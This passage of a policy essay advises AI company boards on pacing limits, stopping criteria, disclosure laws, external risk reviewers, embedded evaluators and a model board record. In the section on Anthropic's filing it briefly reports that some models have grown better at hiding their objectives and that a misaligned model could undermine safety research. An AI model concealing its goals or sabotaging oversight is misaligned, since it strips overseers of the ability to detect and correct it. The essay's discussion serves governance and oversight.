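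The measure has problems that would matter in a board resolution. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. If the first has an average loss of 0.70 per token, the second has 0.70 × 100/120, or about 0.58, and looks much more advanced. Measuring the loss per character would remove most of this difference.

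Gains made after pretraining are harder to account for. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning and leave them free to look for better training methods while they waited. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the loss figure, but conclude that a limit would do some good as part of a wider arrangement.

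The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does less for pacing than its name suggests, since none of its terms limits speed and every signatory is American. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that frontier developers are to have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Still, the companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and the board committee is an obvious body to look after stopping criteria.

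No rival has yet promised to slow down by a set amount, but a board could make a public offer instead of guessing how rivals would respond:

> The company will delay its next frontier training run by 90 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly commit to an equal delay and each admits an evaluator who can verify it.

The company gives up nothing under this promise unless its rivals act, and the promise gives each of them a reason to. A company could evade it by including a rival that will never agree, and the requirement in Anthropic's appendix for evidence about "all competitors" has roughly that effect. Naming two or three rivals is enough if they are the ones close behind. Before publishing the offer, the board would need advice on competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei has written that some useful forms of coordination are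 "legally challenging" and will need government support.

### What a company could achieve by stopping alone

If nobody accepts the offer, a director may reasonably doubt that stopping would do much good. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills within weeks of its announcement. If the other leading developers are usually that close, a pause by Anthropic would delay the most capable AI by a few weeks or months, and the company might have less influence afterward. Even a sincere board might decide that this was a poor use of its one chance to pause.

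The reply has some force against leaving the field, but much less against the narrower measures in the sample resolutions. A company that stops using its newest model for capabilities research can still sell its existing models, pay its staff, study safety and, as Amodei accepts, keep some of its influence on rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company racing towards superintelligence while competing on safety encourages its rivals to do both. If the company dropped back a little, it would give them less encouragement to race.

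Delaying a model that lacks adequate safeguards by even a few weeks can prevent some of the harm it would do before a rival released its own version. Outsiders would also learn more from a stop under a published rule than from a chief executive's decision to wait, because they would know which condition had triggered the stop. That might or might not persuade a government to act.

A board convinced that a full stop would be useless should keep the condition that triggers the criterion but require a smaller response, such as a 90-day hold on one use of one model. In February, Anthropic kept its thresholds but removed its promise to pause.

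## What to disclose and who should check it

If a board adopts a stopping criterion in private, nobody outside the company will know whether the board follows it. Several laws already make AI developers disclose information about their purpose and risks, but none requires directors to say whether they approved a decision because they thought a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

### What the law requires

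Section 366 of Delaware's corporation statute is the closest existing disclosure requirement. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results.

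The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it also decides whether its report addresses the frontier-presence argument. If Anthropic's directors adopted "raise safety standards across the industry" as an objective, they would have to report evidence on whether the company had shaped industry norms. If they adopted "publish safety research" instead, they could comply in full without mentioning a rival. Experts described this leeway to the Associated Press, which also reported that Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus. The motto had no legal force, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it. Anthropic's purpose does have legal force, but a company that sets its own standards will seldom report that it fell short of them. Sarah Kreps's question about what happens when the public benefit becomes costly suggests a better standard. The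 board could report what the company gave up for its purpose in the past two years, and roughly how much revenue each sacrifice cost.

The statement goes only to stockholders. Anthropic now has so many stockholders that its statement would become public at once, but OpenAI Group PBC has no public listing and could share its statement only with its investors. A PBC's certificate or bylaws can require it to publish the statement, issue it more often or use an outside body's standard.

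The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so it files a yearly federal tax return that anyone can read and reports to California's charity registry. These filings cover its finances, pay and main activities. A reader could learn what the Foundation spent on grants, but not why it let its company release a model. The attorneys general can find out more by asking, since OpenAI agreed to regular meetings with California's office.

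Securities law requires a company to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, so it covers a danger to the public only if that danger could also cost investors money. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over omissions that make a statement misleading. A company that never explains its releases therefore runs less legal risk than one that explains them only partly.

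California's SB 53 is the only one of these laws written for frontier AI. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, and must report serious incidents within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes, based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives.

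Under the law, a developer reports how dangerous its model is and what it did about the danger, which it can do without comparing itself to other developers. The law's effect also depends on what the developer promises. Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the separate framework Anthropic wrote contains no binding provisions on internal use. If Calvin is right, the framework requires less of Anthropic than its voluntary policy does, and California can enforce only the framework.

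### What Anthropic told investors

In Anthropic's October registration statement, 93 of the 335 pages (28%) covered risks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

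Anthropic did mention some of those risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wrote that some of its own people share the concern about existential danger. Claude performs a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. But a prospectus presents these risks as ways investors could lose money. For example, Anthropic listed the consequences of models developing too fast for adequate safety measures as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. Chakravorti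 is right that members of the public, who can't escape the risks by selling shares, need a different document.

Anthropic's filing includes a letter in which the founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but leaving every other form of slowing down to the industry as a whole. He also reports that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

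That last statement matters most to a director because it gives a commercial reason for the kind of acceleration that Amodei's essays defend as part of a safety strategy. Both reasons may be sincere, but a stockholder who read only the filing and a citizen who read only the essays would form different ideas of why Anthropic is moving so fast. Neither document records which reason decided a particular vote.

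The amendments disclosed more than Anthropic's original filing. Five days after METR published its assessment of the company's pace, Anthropic admitted that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the change, but directors should notice that investors learned more while an outsider was checking. Anthropic's position on pace also changed within five weeks of the first filing, when it announced small steps it would take alone to slow down.

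### Who can refuse a release

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary for Fortune, Sharma (2026) imagines a launch that customers are waiting for, a safety team that wants more time for tests, and a finance chief who can see that a delay would hurt the quarter's results. Who can insist on the delay, and would it stand if the chief executive objected?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive that decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

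This rule gives management a reason not to put the frontier-presence argument in writing. Anthropic also doesn't have to discuss its competitors unless it rates the industry-wide risk as high and relies partly on marginal risk. In August it rated three of its four main risks no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so it probably didn't have to discuss them. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes. The two views are compatible, since Anthropic was rating present models and Amodei was talking about AI in general. But the case for being at the frontier is also about AI in general, and a disclosure rule tied to present models won't bring it before the board until those models are already very dangerous.

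Outsiders would find it hard to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At November's share price, that stake could cost as much as $150 billion, depending on how many shares carry votes. A suit over the balancing duty requires about $2 million of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the trust's terms.

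Sharma advises boards to have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on executives' pay. Sharma also recommends that anyone who overrides a safeguard sign a record of the reasons before the release, and face known consequences for bypassing the rules. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its listing, so it could probably afford a 90-day delay, and the model would mostly show whose targets depended on avoiding one.

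### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also includes Claude's review of one of the risk assessments, and directors shouldn't mistake that review for an independent opinion.

METR's reviews show what outside reviewers can add. In May it agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". According to Brinsa, METR objected in November that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, the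 company said in its private report that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, it could have published both the estimate and its doubts in a sentence or two without revealing a method.

The policy sets good terms for a full external review. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it, comment publicly within about 30 days, and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and can also request a review itself. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report.

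A full review is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for AI-accelerated research. This could soon cause a dispute, because Anthropic met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not on its newest released model. On a narrow reading, the next report, due by mid-February 2027, might not require a full review. But elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic plans an external review of its risk reports once it reaches the threshold. The board could end the uncertainty now by resolving that the next report will be externally reviewed.

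### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who see only a company's report can't tell what the company left out, and embedded evaluators are meant to fix this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators.

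METR was the first nonprofit to get this access at Anthropic. Six of its staff work there, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is allowed to tell readers that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. These terms are better than those for its October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

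Payment is harder to get right. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the developer they assess or depend on it. METR took no money for its assessment of Anthropic's pace, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR accepted free use of Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool.

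Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose that, but Faculty, the much smaller AI unit that leads the work, might not. A director should therefore ask how much Faculty depends on Anthropic, as well as how much Accenture does.

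Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors can check accounts against known accounting rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove false. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. If that is right, a board has to publish as much of the evidence as it safely can and give its evaluator a definite claim to test. Hiring a respected evaluator and publishing the verdict would not be enough to discharge the board's duty.

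### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts and reports a letter in which the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

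Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company may have good reasons to control how sensitive information is shared, even with an evaluator. But other employees can become cautious without knowing who was right. If they believe they could lose their jobs over a mistake in talking to METR, they will say less, and an evaluator may not notice that information is missing.

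The law gives them limited help. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its scaling policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public, but neither promise expressly covers an ordinary conversation with an evaluator. A board could close the gap with a short rule:

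> Any employee may speak privately to an embedded evaluator about safety without asking a manager. The company will not dismiss or discipline anyone over such a conversation until the safety committee has heard from the employee and the evaluator.

The rule would still let the company act against someone who leaked trade secrets. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could ask to see the investigation's findings and ask whether the safety committee reviewed them before the dismissals. They could also ask METR whether staff have become less willing to talk since October.

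### A model board record

Each of these outside checks would work better if directors wrote down what they relied on when they voted. Suppose a developer can start training its next model in January or wait 90 days. As in the earlier illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the developer leads and 28% if a rival leads after norm-shaping has improved the rival's conduct. Each percentage point added to the developer's chance of leading then cuts the total risk by 0.13 percentage points.

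The board might record that management expects a January start to raise the chance of leading by three percentage points, which would cut the risk by 0.39 points. It also expects this to speed up the whole field by half a month, which would add 0.25 points, so the risk would fall by 0.14 points overall. But the chance of leading could rise by anywhere from zero to six percentage points, and the field could speed up by anywhere from zero to two months. The effect on risk could therefore range from a fall of 0.78 points to a rise of 1.0.

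| Entry | What the board writes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Start training in January instead of waiting 90 days | Public |
| Claim relied on | If we wait, a less careful rival is more likely to lead | Public, except the rival's name, which goes to the regulator and evaluator |
| Evidence | Every paper the directors had, with its author and date | List public; papers to the evaluator |
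| Estimates | Risk falls by 0.14 points (range: falls by 0.78 to rises by 1.0) | Public |
| Cost of waiting | The finance chief's model of a 90-day delay | Regulator only |
| Dissent | Two directors would wait, because the range includes a rise in risk | Public, in their own words; names optional |
| Financial interests | Each director's holding, and what a 10% rise in the shares would add to it | Public |
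| Stopping criteria | Training stops if the evaluator finds that the rival has postponed its model, or that the field has sped up by more than a month | Public |
| Overrides | Who may set a criterion aside, with reasons signed beforehand | Public within 30 days |
| Next review | 30 April 2027, or as soon as a criterion applies | Public |
| Annex | Training methods, security weaknesses and legal advice | Withheld, but the evaluator sees the first two |

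The estimates entry would probably cause the most argument. A board that saw only the central figure would approve the plan. If it also saw the range, which I expect would include zero for many boards, it would have to admit that it didn't know whether starting early made the world safer. It could still approve the plan, but it would have to record its reason for taking the risk instead of waiting.

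 Few of them would enjoy publishing it.

The entry on financial interests would be uncomfortable too. It would show that Dario or Daniela Amodei would gain more than $400 million if the shares rose 10%, even after their pledges to give most of the money away. Delaware law doesn't treat this as a conflict, but a reader weighing a director's forecast about a rival would want to know it. Legal advice stays in the annex because showing it to outsiders can end its confidentiality.

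The directors of OpenAI's company would need to add one more entry to their record. They must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues, so the record should state whether the decision concerned a safety issue and, if so, confirm that they gave no weight to stockholders' gains.

### Rivals, lawsuits and boilerplate

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but most of the record contains no methods. The sensitive parts are the company's timetable and its forecast of a rival's, since a rival that learns it is only weeks behind may cut corners to catch up. The board could show those dates to the evaluator at once and publish them six months later, when they would be of little use to a competitor but would still let readers check whether the forecast was right. Withheld papers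 may become public anyway, since Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The record would also help people who want to sue. It would be the first board paper stockholders asked to inspect, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the dissent. But a board with no record of its reasons would be exposed too, in the same way that gaps in the minutes exposed Blue Bell's directors.

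Under securities law, a company is often safer disclosing its doubts than expressing only confidence. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. "We believe our presence makes AI safer" is such an opinion, and a published range and dissent would supply the missing facts. Federal law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but this doesn't cover forecasts in an initial public offering. Some legal risk would remain, which might lead directors to write less frankly. An attorney general or a legislature could reduce that temptation by requiring the record from every frontier developer.

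The most likely failure is boilerplate. Mowshowitz describes registration statements as mostly repetition, and lawyers could easily reduce the model record to a statement that the board "considered competitive dynamics". But regular reporting can produce specific and embarrassing facts. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that had gone unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is, and revised its earlier assessment of that risk as a result.

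A board can make it harder to be vague by requiring numbers, names and dates, and by applying the mirror test to the draft. The secretary should send the draft back if a careless rival's directors could sign it too. Each new record should also open with the last record's forecasts and what happened. Directors who predicted in January that a rival would release its model by April would then have to report in April whether it did.
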